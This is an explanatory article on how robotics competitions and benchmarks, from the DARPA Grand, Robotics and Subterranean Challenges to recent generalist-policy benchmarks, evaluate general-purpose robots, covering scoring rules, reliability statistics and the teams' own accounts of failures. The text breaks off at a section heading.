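# What robotics competitions teach about evaluating general-purpose robots and embodied AI agents

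## What it means to test a general-purpose robot

In a robotics competition, several teams bring robots to the same place and attempt the same tasks under the same rules. Amigoni, Bastianelli and colleagues (2015), in *Competitions for Benchmarking*, date the popularity of such contests to the 1970s. The best known is probably the Grand Challenge of 2004 and 2005, for which DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited teams to send driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. For most of this history each robot had one job, and a contest could test that job. Since about 2020 researchers have been training programs meant to let a single robot do many tasks on request, such as packing a box or clearing a table. How to test such a robot is much less obvious, because nobody has listed all the tasks it is supposed to do.

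### Terms

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses and acts through a body, physical or simulated. Researchers still disagree about whether a simulated body counts. In *From Machine Learning to Robotics*, Roy, Posner and colleagues (2021) require only that the environment, simulated or not, enforce physical constraints. In *Embodied AI Agents*, Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025) argue that a robot lacks the autonomy of a true AI agent if a person controls it remotely or it follows a pre-programmed script, which excludes some of the most famous competition robots.

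The part of the robot under test is often its policy, a program (usually a trained neural network) that turns sensor readings into movements. A generalist policy can carry out many tasks by following instructions. Many generalist policies are vision-language-action models, which developers build by taking a model trained on images and text and training it further to output robot movements. They hope that what the model learned about cups from pictures will carry over to a cup the robot has never held. It may not, because recognising a new cup does not establish how to grip it, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues point out in a survey of the field (*Physical AI*, 2026).

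People can take part in a robot's work to different degrees. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot directly from a distance. Under supervised autonomy, the robot plans and moves by itself while a person picks targets, approves steps or corrects errors. Any help a person gives during a run is an intervention.

A held-out task is a task, object or scene that the testers hide from the developers until the test. Held-out tasks are important for testing general-purpose robots because without them, nobody can tell whether a robot can handle new tables or has only practiced on the one in the test.

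### One robot, four verdicts

Suppose a company builds a household robot, and someone asks it to clear a kitchen table. People might watch it attempt this on four kinds of occasions.

| Occasion | Who chooses the task | Who controls the conditions | How often the robot repeats it | Who may help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public demonstration | The makers | The makers | Viewers usually see one run | Anyone, and the makers need not mention it |
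| Competition | The organisers | The organisers, at their own site and hour | Usually a handful of scored runs | Whoever the rules allow, often at a cost in points |
| Benchmark | The benchmark's designers | The tester, following a written protocol | Often ten or more trials per task | Usually nobody during a trial; often a person between trials |
| Daily operation | The customer | Nobody entirely | For as long as the robot is in service | Bystanders, staff on site or remote operators |

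A company's video of its robot clearing a table is a public demonstration, meant to show that the robot can do the task. The company chose the kitchen and the crockery, and viewers do not learn how many attempts came before the one on film. Behnke's 2006 workshop paper *Robot Competitions* compares this "proof by video" to proof by example, because a robot that works once on film may not work every time, or under slightly less controlled conditions.

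Now the robot goes to a competition. At ten in the morning, it starts work in a mock kitchen it has never entered, with a time limit. It carries off the plates, drops a glass jug and runs out of time before it clears the cutlery. The judges give it partial credit for the steps it completed, and it finishes fourth.

A laboratory then runs the robot through a benchmark of fifty trials, with the same six objects in the same places each time. The robot clears the whole table in forty of them, a success rate of 80%. In a household that eats three meals a day, the same rate would mean about four failures a week. This assumes that the home is as easy as the laboratory, but the family's table will also have homework among the plates and an unfinished cup of coffee. Whether the family is satisfied may also depend on who deals with the failures. If a remote operator quietly takes over each time, the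 plates still reach the dishwasher even though the robot has not cleared the table by itself.

These four verdicts can all be correct about the same machine, and they can rest on different ideas of what "clear" means. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that washes a cup. The cup may be dirty even if every motion succeeds, so cleanliness needs its own observable criterion. Similarly, a tester has to decide before the first trial whether "clear" means free of crumbs.

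Rules about help need equally close reading. The euROBIN Coopetition, a contest held in Nancy in November 2024, let teams teleoperate their robots but gave more points for autonomy. Serra, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability Through Cooperative Competitions*, set out the scoring. Each completed step of a task earns

*l* × (*b* × (1 + *q*/50) − *p*)

points, where *b* is the base score, *q* a mark from 0 to 10 for the quality of the performance, *p* the penalties for things like collisions, and *l* a factor between 0 and 1 that rises with autonomy. The organisers also wanted teams to share components, so a step completed with another team's component earned ten times as much, less a 25% royalty to its developers. Take a step with a base score of 10, a quality mark of 5 and no penalties. A fully autonomous robot running only its own team's software earns 11 points. If the autonomy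 factor for teleoperation were one half (an invented figure), a teleoperated robot with a borrowed gripper would keep about 41. That is a sensible way to reward sharing. It also means that nobody should read the final ranking as a ranking of autonomy.

### Why robots are harder to test than software

A software team can run a test ten thousand times overnight and start every run from exactly the same state, but a team testing a physical robot can do neither. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with 18 tasks on real two-armed robots, reports putting one policy through 180 trials in 202 minutes, including resets. It presents this pace of about 67 seconds a trial as quick, yet ten thousand trials would take nearly eight days without a break. An operator also has to be present. *R2S-Eval* (2026) measured operator time for conventional tests of six policies and found that it grew roughly in proportion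 to the amount of testing. Testers therefore ration trials. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) is largely about how to use a maximum of 100 trials, by choosing which camera viewpoint, table height and object position to try next.

Much of the operator's work is resetting the scene between trials. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) describes a series of benchmarks that specify the starting scene precisely but still need a person to rebuild it before every trial. AutoEval tries to remove that person by training a second policy to restore the scene and a classifier to judge success. Both are specific to one task, which is manageable when the task has a single step. A longer task, such as clearing a table, is harder to reset because the robot may stop at any point and leave objects anywhere. *ScaleEvals* (2026) avoids resets by letting five generalist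 policies continue from whatever scene they have produced, with acrylic barriers to keep the objects within reach. An operator is still called by chat message when an arm develops a hardware fault.

Resets are also never exact. Small differences in object placement, lighting or hardware wear can change a task's difficulty considerably, according to *CLIFT* (2026). Robots of the same model differ too. In *Accessible Interfaces for the Development and Deployment of Robotic Platforms*, Daniele (2023) ran one driving program on three small cars of identical design and found more variation between cars than between repeated runs on one car. Daniele advises testing on several copies of the robot and reporting the spread along with the average.

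Even if robots were free and never broke, they would still be hard to test because their actions change the situations they face next. Researchers can use a fixed collection of photographs to test a program that labels them, because its answer to one photograph does not alter the next. But a robot that knocks a cup with its elbow then faces a different table, which no earlier recording contains. Roy and colleagues argue that this feedback loop usually rules out testing on stored data. They note that KITTI, a collection of recorded driving data, helped progress in perception for self-driving cars but did not have a similar effect on decision making.

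The loop also makes failures hard to diagnose. When a gripper misses the cup, the robot may have had an outdated estimate of the cup's position, chosen an unsuitable grip or moved too late, and these errors look much alike to someone watching.

### Realism, repeatability and cost

Testers want conditions that are realistic, exactly reproducible and affordable, but they rarely get all three. Simulation is cheap and repeatable, but *XPolicyLab* (2026) reports that policies' rankings on real robots only partly matched their rankings in simulation. It concludes that the cost of physical trials now limits progress.

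On real hardware, testers can make results more repeatable by narrowing the test. The CLIFT team fixed six starting layouts for packing a box, ten for inserting a cup and five for handing over a plate, and ran 100 trials of each task from these layouts in every round of training. This makes successive versions of a policy comparable, but it doesn't show how any of them would handle a new layout.

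In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) describe moving their tests from laboratory conditions to public places over three years. One of their three robots collects litter in parks. For its public test, the panel scattered a counted number of cigarette butts and bottle caps in front of a Munich museum, so that it knew exactly what the robot had missed. The panel could not control the weather, the noise, the network or the passers-by. The robots' software also kept changing, and nobody systematically recorded the versions, which Memmesheimer and colleagues acknowledge limits exact reproducibility. I think few tests outside a laboratory would do much better.

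### Are competitions experiments?

Roboticists have argued for decades about what kind of evidence competitions produce. In 2006, Behnke argued in their favour, because researchers usually report results for their own robot, in their own laboratory, on tasks they chose themselves, so no one can compare the results. In a contest, every team must leave the laboratory and run the same course at a scheduled time. Behnke conceded that contests evaluate whole systems, so it is often unclear which component explains a win or a loss. He wanted organisers to add tests of subsystems and require winners to publish technical descriptions.

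In *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research*, Anderson, Baltes and Cheng (2011) highly valued the public nature of competitions, because a failure in front of an audience is hard to leave out of the record, whereas failures seldom reach the scientific literature. But they thought that detailed rules encourage teams to design robots around the rules. In one robot soccer league, teams relied on fast omnidirectional drives and on a bar that spins the ball against the robot. These devices have no equivalent in human soccer and are easier to develop than good AI. Teams that had invested in such hardware also had a say in the rules. Anderson, Baltes and Cheng favoured testing robots on a wider range of tasks. In HuroCup, a contest for humanoid robots that they helped to organise, the same robot competes in eight events for a combined score, so equipment that helps in only one event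 is a burden in the others.

Amigoni and colleagues tried to bring competitions and experiments together. They wrote that an experiment evaluates a specific hypothesis, while a competition usually evaluates general abilities. They also set out two requirements for experiments. An experiment is reproducible if other people can get the same result from the same starting conditions, and repeatable if the result holds over a number of trials and is not due to chance. Their contest, RoCKIn, first held in Toulouse in 2014, made some progress towards reproducibility. The organisers published detailed specifications of the test sites and collected complete data from 52 of 76 runs. Following Behnke's request, they also tested some functions separately. For object recognition, they positioned each robot beforehand so that bad navigation could not affect the result.

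Repeatability proved harder. Teams could attempt each household task up to five times, and the best run decided the winner. The best run is a fair basis for awarding a prize but a poor estimate of reliability. If runs are independent, a robot that clears the table one time in five has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Amigoni and colleagues recognised the problem and said that the 2014 data could not yet support a statistical analysis.

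Later writers have mostly considered competitions useful but insufficient. Amigoni and Schiaffonati, in *Explorative Experiments in Autonomous Robotics*, observed that rigorous experimental methods were not yet fully part of the field's practice. A *Nature Machine Intelligence* editorial, *Robotics and the art of science* (2019), praised contests but held that they "cannot replace rigorous experimental research". Roy and colleagues invoked Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Norton and Flynn (2024), in *Towards Using Multiple Iterated, Reproduced, and Replicated Experiments with Robots (MIRRER)*, proposed reproducing the conditions of robot experiments to judge how far a capability generalises. In 2026, *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance* called competitions only a partial solution to poor reproducibility.

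The critics make the stronger case against calling a competition an experiment. A few runs, of which only the best counts, cannot establish how often a robot works or why it fails. But Behnke's point still holds, because a contest, unlike a public demonstration, can expose a robot that works only in its own lab.

### The main contests and benchmarks

The last column below affects how to read any score, because when an operator takes part, the result also reflects the quality of the operator's interface. *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (2024) makes this point about the rescue and disaster contests.

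| Name | Year | Task | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCup soccer | Since 1997 | Play soccer against another team of robots | Autonomous |
| RoboCup Rescue | Since 2001 | Find simulated victims in rough terrain | Mostly remote-controlled, some autonomy |
| FIRA HuroCup | Since 2002 | Eight athletic events for one humanoid (2009 rules) | Autonomous |
| DARPA Grand Challenge | 2004, 2005 | Drive a desert course | Autonomous |
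| RoboCup@Home | Since 2006 | Household tasks in a mock home | Autonomous |
| DARPA Urban Challenge | 2007 | Drive in traffic and obey traffic laws | Autonomous |
| DARPA Robotics Challenge | 2013–2015 | Disaster-response tasks | Supervised, with some teleoperation |
| RoCKIn | 2014, 2015 | Tasks in a mock apartment and a mock factory | Autonomous |
| Amazon Picking and Robotics Challenges | 2015–2017 | Pick and stow warehouse items | Autonomous |
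| Habitat point navigation | 2019 | Reach a given point in a simulated building | Autonomous |
| DARPA Subterranean Challenge | 2019–2021 | Search tunnels and caves | Supervised |
| ANA Avatar XPRIZE | 2022 (final) | Act and converse through a distant robot | Remote-controlled |
| euROBIN Coopetition | 2024 | Industrial, household and outdoor tasks | Mixed, with more points for autonomy |
| RoboDojo | 2026 | 18 tasks on real two-armed robots, plus simulation | Autonomous |
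| ScaleEvals | 2026 | Continuous play with objects in table and room scenes | Autonomous, with an operator for hardware faults |

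## DARPA's contests for vehicles, disaster robots and underground search

Between 2004 and 2021, DARPA held two desert races, a drive through city traffic, a disaster-response contest and an underground search. The rules changed a lot from one contest to the next, so it is hard to interpret the results without knowing which rules applied. For example, a contest that forbids people to help a fallen robot tests something different from one that allows help with a ten-minute penalty.

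### Two races in the desert

On 13 March 2004, fifteen driverless vehicles attempted a 142-mile route through the Mojave Desert. DARPA had offered $1 million for the fastest to finish in less than ten hours, but none finished. The best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered about seven miles before it took a hairpin bend too fast. Another went into reverse when it encountered sagebrush. DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006) says that many people still considered the race a success because of the interest it created. According to DARPA (2014), the agency announced a second race one day later.

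That race, on 8 October 2005, had a $2 million prize and a 132-mile route in southern Nevada that vehicles had to drive by themselves. Teams learned the exact route only two hours before they started, and DARPA had kept the surrounding area closed since late July to prevent scouting. Teams therefore had to build vehicles that could handle desert tracks they had never driven. The route came with boundaries and speed limits, so the vehicles did not have to find their own way. They had to stay on the route and avoid obstacles through more than 50 sharp turns. DARPA judged all 23 finalists mechanically capable of finishing, which meant the race largely compared their software.

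Five vehicles finished. Stanford University's Stanley won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of the second-place vehicle. The last of the five, a large truck called TerraMax, had to stop at sunset for the safety of the crew following it and finished the next day. At its average speed of 10.2 miles an hour, the route would have taken about 13 hours of driving, well over the time limit. The median finalist stopped after 26 miles.

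DARPA also checked how well it had chosen the finalists. Staff scored five-minute videos from 136 teams, visited 118 of them to watch three runs each on a standard course of about 200 metres, and then tested 43 semi-finalists on a 2.5-mile track. Results at each stage, including the video scores, correlated with performance in the race. The video scores were more informative than Behnke's complaint about "proof by video" would suggest, but staff scored every video against the same criteria and then went to see the vehicles for themselves, which viewers of a company's video can rarely do.

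DARPA concluded that the race had shown "conclusively" that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at militarily relevant speeds and distances. One finisher would have been enough to support that claim, and the race had five. DARPA also acknowledged that nobody had yet built a vehicle that could operate safely in all environments, and gave cities as an example of an environment that was still too difficult.

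### Driving in traffic

The Urban Challenge followed in November 2007 at an air base in Victorville, California. Eleven vehicles reached the final, a 60-mile course with a six-hour limit. They had to merge, pass, park and handle intersections, and they returned to the starting point after each mission to get the next one. One vehicle's mistake could change the situation another faced, whereas in the desert DARPA had started the vehicles five minutes apart to keep them away from one another.

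Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) describes 150 DARPA officials using the 2007 California Driver Handbook to judge the vehicles. Infractions counted along with time, so a team could not win on speed alone, and a vehicle gained little by making an illegal turn to save a minute.

The Register (2007) reported that six of the eleven cars finished, three of them after the time limit. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won, ahead of Stanford's Junior and Virginia Tech's Odin. DARPA's own accounts disagree about which car crossed the line first. An archived account has Junior finishing at 1:43 pm and Boss a minute later, while the current one has Boss finishing at 1:43 pm and Junior 19 minutes later. Officials reviewed the data on infractions and run times overnight before naming Boss the winner.

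### A disaster contest that began in simulation

After the Fukushima nuclear disaster in 2011, DARPA held the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for robots that could work in places too dangerous for people. It cost the agency $96.6 million, according to Robohub's *DARPA's Robotics Challenge* (2015). Unlike the driverless vehicles, these robots had human operators. DARPA wanted supervised autonomy, so that an operator would only have to tell a robot to open a door.

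The first round took place in simulation in June 2013. A simulated humanoid had to get into a vehicle and drive it, walk over increasingly rough ground, and connect a hose to a spigot. Each task came in five configurations, with different object positions, friction and network conditions, and every team faced the same fifteen runs. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) won with 52 of 60 points, including all 20 for walking and 19 for the hose. *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017) lists the team's score for each run. IHMC scored 1, 1, 3, 4 and 4 out of 4 on the five driving runs, so a single run could have made its driving look either very poor or perfect.

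A draft of DARPA's *Virtual Robotics Challenge Rules* (2012) also made the volume of data passing between operator and robot the first tie-breaker. The draft calls data volume a "surrogate" for autonomy, presumably because a robot that works by itself needs fewer instructions. But IHMC designed an interface that gave the operator only the necessary information, and reported that this allowed it to keep the robot's autonomy minimal. Low data volume could therefore result from either an autonomous robot or a well-designed interface.

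### The 2013 Trials

At the Trials in Homestead, Florida, in December 2013, sixteen teams used real robots to attempt eight separate tasks, with 30 minutes for each. Teams could earn up to three points per task for progress, plus a fourth for completing it without an intervention. Operators sat out of sight of their robots, and their connection alternated between 1 megabit per second with a 0.1-second delay and 0.1 megabits per second with a 1-second delay. Controlling every joint by hand is slow over such a connection, so teams had a reason to let the robot do more on its own. Safety lines caught any robot that fell.

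The Japanese team SCHAFT won with 27 of 32 points, followed by IHMC with 20 and Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue with 18. Gill Pratt, who managed the programme for DARPA, had said beforehand that it would be thrilling if one team scored half the points, and four teams did.

Because the tasks were separate, teams could also refit their robots between them. IHMC gave its robot two mechanical hands for clearing debris, a hand and a hook for turning valves, two hooks for opening doors, and no hands for the ladder. A robot alone in a damaged building would have to do all of these tasks with one set of attachments.

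### The 2015 Finals

At the Finals in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015, 23 teams had one hour to complete eight tasks in a single circuit. Erik Sofge reviewed each task in Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* and found nearly all of them easier than DARPA had promised in 2012. Most were also easier than their counterparts at the Trials.

| Task in the Finals | What the robot had to do | Nearest equivalent at the Trials |
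|---|---|---|
| Driving | Drive a utility vehicle to a mock facility | Drive an obstacle course, then get out |
| Getting out | Climb out of the vehicle | Part of the driving task |
| Door | Open one door and go through | Open three doors, one of them weighted to close itself |
| Valve | Turn one valve through a full circle | Close three valves |
| Wall | Cut a hole in drywall around a marked circle | Cut a triangle out of drywall |
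| Surprise | Pull down a switch (first day) or move a plug to another socket (second day) | None; the Trials had a fire hose to connect |
| Rubble | Cross cinder blocks or get past eight pieces of debris | Cross ramps and cinder blocks; separately, clear ten pieces of debris |
| Stairs | Climb four stairs | Climb an industrial ladder about 2.4 metres high |

But DARPA made the conditions much harder by removing the power cords, network cables and safety lines, cutting the total time from four hours to one, and making communications worse.

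DARPA degraded communications to simulate radio interference in a damaged power station and to make step-by-step remote control impractical. This only partly worked. Knight (2015) reported in *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge* that a person could often still step in when something went wrong, and that spectators found it hard to tell when a robot was acting by itself. Pratt called the robots "mostly just puppets". MIT's operators could point to an area that might contain a lever and leave the robot to plan the rest. Team NimbRo Rescue, from the University of Bonn, preferred direct control, with nine people handling different tasks, one of whom wore a virtual-reality headset at one point. Both teams scored seven points, but NimbRo was faster.

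DARPA removed the safety lines to test whether robots could stay upright and survive a fall. In June 2014 it had announced that nobody would be allowed to touch a robot that fell or got stuck. By the time of the Finals, a team could put its robot back on its feet for a ten-minute penalty. Pratt reasoned that rescuers might have a second robot to send in. A fall no longer had to end a run, and nearly every team whose robot fell took the penalty. Only Tartan Rescue's CHIMP got up by itself, and it went on to complete all eight tasks with less than five minutes left.

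The surprise task was the only held-out task, meaning that teams could not rehearse it exactly. Magnets held the plug in place, which made the task easier, and it was worth only one of the eight points. For the driving task, teams were allowed to adapt the vehicle. IHMC's robot was too big for the driver's seat, so the team added a steering handle, a second accelerator pedal and a step on the passenger side, and stuck a checkerboard pattern on the hood to help the robot locate itself. The driving point is therefore weak evidence that the robot could have driven a vehicle it found at a disaster site.

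Each completed task earned one point, and time broke ties. Teams ran once on each day, and the better run counted.

| Team | Points in the Finals (of 8) | Time (min:s) | Points at the Trials (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | 8 | 44:28 | 8 |
| IHMC Robotics | 8 | 50:26 | 20 |
| Tartan Rescue | 8 | 55:15 | 18 |
| NimbRo Rescue | 7 | 34:00 | New team |
| RoboSimian | 7 | 47:59 | 14 |
| MIT | 7 | 50:25 | 16 |
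| WPI-CMU | 7 | 56:06 | 11 |

This scoring rewarded caution. NimbRo was more than ten minutes faster than the winner but missed one task, which put it fourth. IHMC's robot fell twice on the first day and scored seven points. The team deliberately slowed down on the second day and scored eight. KAIST, the South Korean winner, had no plan for getting its robot up after a fall, and according to Popular Science it took great care to avoid falling.

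KAIST beat the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) by just under six minutes, less than the time lost to one reset. IHMC believed that with two more runs its team could have finished in about 35 minutes, fast enough to win. Losing teams tend to make such estimates, but in the laboratory IHMC's robot had completed everything except the driving in under 40 minutes.

### Was the 2015 contest a bust?

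Sofge wrote the article about a month after the Finals and called the contest a failure by its own goals. In 2012, DARPA had described robots that would climb ladders and break through a concrete wall. In 2015, most robots never reached the drywall, and the winner needed almost 45 minutes for tasks that Sofge thought a kindergartner could finish in ten. Sofge also complained that the contest had encouraged fragile designs. No team, he wrote, had fully rehearsed falling and recovering without a safety line, although Pratt had advised it. Sofge proposed another contest in which every robot would have to fall, so that teams would prioritize durability.

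The contest's defenders drew on much the same facts. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* points out that 19 teams scored and ten earned more than half the points, even though conditions were much harder than at the Trials. Marc Raibert, the founder of Boston Dynamics, which built the Atlas robots that several teams used, told Knight that the contest gave everybody a chance to see how hard robotics is. Jun-Ho Oh, who led the winning team, said in an account published by KAIST that competition was not the main purpose. DARPA says it holds such events "to prove the possible".

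Sofge was mostly judging the robots, and there is little to dispute in that judgment. They were nowhere near ready for a disaster, and the contest was useful because it made this obvious to thousands of spectators. It was also a reasonable test. Three teams completed every task, four scored nothing and the rest fell in between, which is far more informative than the 2004 race, when every vehicle failed early. If the Finals had included the ladder and the concrete wall, every robot might have failed early too.

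Sofge's criticism of the rules is harder to answer, and the organisers later gave it some support. Pippine, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)*, warned that organisers are tempted to adjust the difficulty so that more teams can finish, and that small rule changes can have unintended consequences. They advised finalising the rules several months in advance, even if they are imperfect. For example, robots at a disaster site will fall where nobody can reach them, but because of the ten-minute penalty, the Finals hardly measured whether they could get up again.

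DARPA responded to the poor results of its 2004 race by holding a second one, which five vehicles finished. Sofge hoped it would respond to the 2015 Finals in the same way, but DARPA had never planned to continue the contest after them.

### Searching underground

DARPA's next large robotics contest, the Subterranean Challenge, began in 2018 and asked teams to search tunnels, underground city structures and caves. It ended in September 2021 with a final in the Louisville Mega Cavern that combined all three settings. Robots had to find objects such as backpacks, mobile phones and mannequins representing survivors. According to DARPA's *SubT*, a report earned one point if it named the right type of object and gave a position within five metres of the true one. A rescue team needs both pieces of information, because knowing only that a survivor is somewhere in a mine is of little help.

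DARPA hid 40 objects for the final and allowed each team 45 reports, according to its *Competition Rules Final Event* (2021). The cap prevented teams from reporting every doubtful shape. Teams knew the ten types of object in advance, but not the number of each or the course. DARPA planned to block passages, add obstacles and move objects between runs, and it isolated the crews so that those still waiting could not learn from those who had finished. These measures made it much harder to succeed with a map prepared in advance, which would be useless in a newly collapsed mine.

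Only one person, the Human Supervisor, could communicate with the robots once they entered the course. Up to four colleagues could repair robots and change batteries at the entrance, but were not allowed to see any maps or images from inside. DARPA permitted teleoperation but warned that the poor radio link would probably make it unworkable. Since one person could not steer a whole group of robots at once, teams had a strong reason to build robots that explored by themselves. The supervisor could still examine the robots' findings before sending them to DARPA, so the score also reflects that person's judgement.

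No team member could enter the course to rescue a robot, and DARPA told teams in the rules to expect losses. It set no limit on the number of robots, which favoured teams with spares. CERBERUS, a team of universities and companies from several countries, relied mainly on four legged robots.

The final ranking depended on a single 60-minute run. Each team's two 30-minute runs on the preceding days did not count. CERBERUS and the Australian-led team CSIRO Data61 each found 23 of the 40 objects, and CERBERUS won because it submitted its last successful report slightly earlier. The other six teams scored 18, 17, 13, 7, 2 and 2, according to Robohub's *Team CERBERUS wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2021).

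A parallel contest took place in simulation, under much better statistical conditions. Teams submitted their software, and DARPA ran it several times in each of several worlds that nobody had seen. In the rules, DARPA defines the score as

(1/*m*) × Σᵢ [(1/*n*) × Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ]

where *m* is the number of worlds, *n* the number of repetitions in each, and *s*ᵢⱼ the number of points in repetition *j* of world *i*. Suppose that a team scores 10 and 14 in one world and 4 and 8 in another. Its averages are 12 and 6, so its final score is 9. Averaging over repetitions reduces the influence of luck, and averaging over worlds makes it harder to win with software that suits only one of them.

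Open Robotics' *DARPA SubT Final Competition* reports that nine teams deployed 58 simulated robots in eight worlds, and that the robots travelled more than 12,000 kilometres. The simulator blocked radio signals through rock and set off rockfalls as robots passed. A team called Dynamo won. No organiser could afford that many runs with physical robots, but the simulated results depend on how faithfully the designers modelled mud, smoke and broken hardware.

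### What one event can show

The staged contests are good evidence of what a robot can do when its builders do not control the test. IHMC reported that its robot succeeded more than 80% of the time on every task, both in the laboratory and in practice at the site, yet the robot fell twice in its first scored run. A public demonstration would probably have shown one of the successful attempts.

One event cannot establish how often the robot would succeed. If a robot had an 80% chance of completing each of eight independent tasks, it would complete the whole course in 17% of runs and would have a 31% chance of doing so at least once in two runs. At 90% per task, these figures would be 43% and 68%. A score of seven or eight in Pomona is therefore compatible with quite different levels of reliability. The same caution applies to the underground final, where one more object would have given CSIRO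 Data61 the victory.

A contest result is also weak evidence of how a robot would do on tasks that were not on the course. The vehicles that crossed the desert in 2005 had not shown that they could handle an intersection, so DARPA needed another contest to test that. Likewise, climbing four stairs in 2015 did not show that a robot could climb a ladder. The Subterranean Challenge varied the conditions most, but only within one job, searching for listed types of object.

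DARPA still runs contests of this kind. In its Triage Challenge, teams compete at assessing casualties. In June 2026, DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) replaced the earlier ranking procedure with qualifying rounds that lead to a championship. Teams that advance will have to perform more than once, although the contest still tests only one kind of work.

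## Why the robots failed, as their teams reported it

MIT's robot scored seven points on the first day of the 2015 Finals and six on the second. The scores do not record why it missed the other points, so the explanation has to come from the people who built and operated it. Teams' post-mortems can explain a failure, but they depend on what the team noticed, remembered and was willing to publish.

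### Asking the teams

For *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues asked all the teams to report voluntarily what had caused the main events of their runs. Many teams did, and the researchers put the reports online and compared them with videos of the contest. They wanted data on falls, failed attempts, long pauses and operator errors. They were also unhappy with coverage such as a compilation of falling robots by the magazine IEEE Spectrum, which got 1.4 million views in its first month. They thought such videos taught the public little except that robots are slow and fall down.

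They also hoped to settle two arguments. One was between two teams with ties to Carnegie Mellon University. Tartan Rescue's robot, CHIMP, could roll on tracks, so falling was not supposed to be a concern. WPI-CMU, a joint team with Worcester Polytechnic Institute, used an Atlas, which walks on two legs. Yet CHIMP fell and had two very different runs, while the Atlas stayed upright and performed almost identically on both days. CHIMP's operators tried to go as fast as possible, whereas WPI-CMU finished its first run with about 30 seconds of the hour left. Some people therefore claimed CHIMP would not have fallen if it had gone as slowly as the Atlas. In the other argument, the Japanese press blamed a lack of autonomy for the disappointing results of Japan's teams.

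Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that any robot fell because it was moving fast. Hurrying did cause trouble for the operators, and all of the top six teams made a major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Haste may therefore have hurt CHIMP by causing its operators to make mistakes, but nobody tested this by running CHIMP slowly. The researchers were not neutral, since most of them belonged to WPI-CMU, which had chosen a slow strategy because it expected its rivals to rush and make mistakes. WPI-CMU finished seventh, just outside the top six.

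The teams' approaches to autonomy were more alike than was assumed in the argument. Operators typically marked an object in a camera image or laser scan, then the robot planned a movement that they could correct. No robot was fully autonomous or fully teleoperated, even within a single task. The similarity was greatest among the leading Atlas teams, so it does not show how the Japanese robots compared.

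Most teams also wrote only one plan for each task, because DARPA had told them so much about the tasks in advance. Given an instruction like "close valve 204", no robot could have found the valve and chosen a suitable method. Most of the reported failures happened on tasks the teams had rehearsed for months.

### Seven kinds of failure

The failures fall into roughly seven kinds. Some of the cases below come from MIT's summary of its runs, IEEE Spectrum's *DRC finals CMU CHIMP gets up after fall*, and the team reports and analyses collected in Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2018).

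| Kind of failure | A case from the Finals | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Operator error | MIT's team left the robot's throttle program running after the drive, and the robot fell out of the car onto its face | MIT |
| Brittle behaviour | KAIST had problems with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with | Atkeson and colleagues |
| Undetected software bug | A bug that IHMC had missed in testing helped cause a fall on the stairs | Atkeson and colleagues |
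| Hardware and heat | Forearm motors on Atlas robots overheated and shut down automatically | Atkeson and colleagues |
| Lost communications | WPI-CMU lost contact with its robot for at least six minutes in a zone that should have had a full connection | Atkeson and colleagues |
| Failure to notice an error | One of CHIMP's limbs caught on the car; the operators may not have realised, and CHIMP kept trying to get out until it toppled back in | IEEE Spectrum |
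| Failure to recover | Teams whose robots dropped the plug in the surprise task gave up the attempt, and no robot tried to pick it up again | Spenko and colleagues |

Many failures fit more than one row. MIT's summary calls the fall from the car a "human programming error". In Retro Report's *Teaching robots to do easy stuff is still hard*, a team member calls it "just a user error", because someone had forgotten to turn off one of about a hundred processes. An engineer could equally blame the software, which let the robot start climbing out while its foot was still working the throttle. The fall broke the robot's right arm. The team took the ten-minute penalty and did everything left-handed except the drilling, which needed two hands.

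MIT's second run was even harder to classify, because so many things went wrong in sequence that picking one cause would be arbitrary. The robot pressed the drill too hard against the wall, and its wrist began to heat up towards its automatic shutoff temperature. The operators backed the robot away and restarted the cut, but the bit slipped out. While they tried to correct this, the drill's five-minute safety timer turned it off, and the robot could not easily turn it back on. They then had the robot punch the wall, but the wall did not break. When they gave up and moved on, the robot fell because of a bug in how its controller handled headings. Such bugs occur when software treats 359 degrees and 1 degree as far apart, although they are almost the same direction.

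#### Small differences from the practice course

Brittle behaviour most undermines claims based on laboratory tests. The Japanese team AIST-NEDO misjudged the level of the ground by 4 cm, and its robot fell as it came off the rough terrain. CHIMP had trouble with changes in friction. WPI-CMU had to adjust settings that had long been stable on its replica of the course, perhaps because the robot was running on a battery for the first time. Spenko and colleagues note that several teams also blamed failures on late, minor changes to the tasks.

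IHMC tried to guard against failure by practising on terrain harder than the test's. Its mock terrain was 34% higher and 40% longer than the real one and had no flat areas. Three operators made thirteen practice runs on it without a failure. This is better evidence than runs on an exact replica would have given, but a robot that fails one time in ten would still get through all thirteen about a quarter of the time.

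Some teams had no such practice. WPI-CMU's safety frame was too low for a full staircase, and the team did not trust its robot to climb without a safety line, so the robot first climbed a full staircase at the Finals. DARPA allowed no safety lines at the rehearsal just before the contest, and WPI-CMU and IHMC skipped most of the tasks there. WPI-CMU did so because it feared a fall would wreck its robot.

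#### Bugs and broken arms

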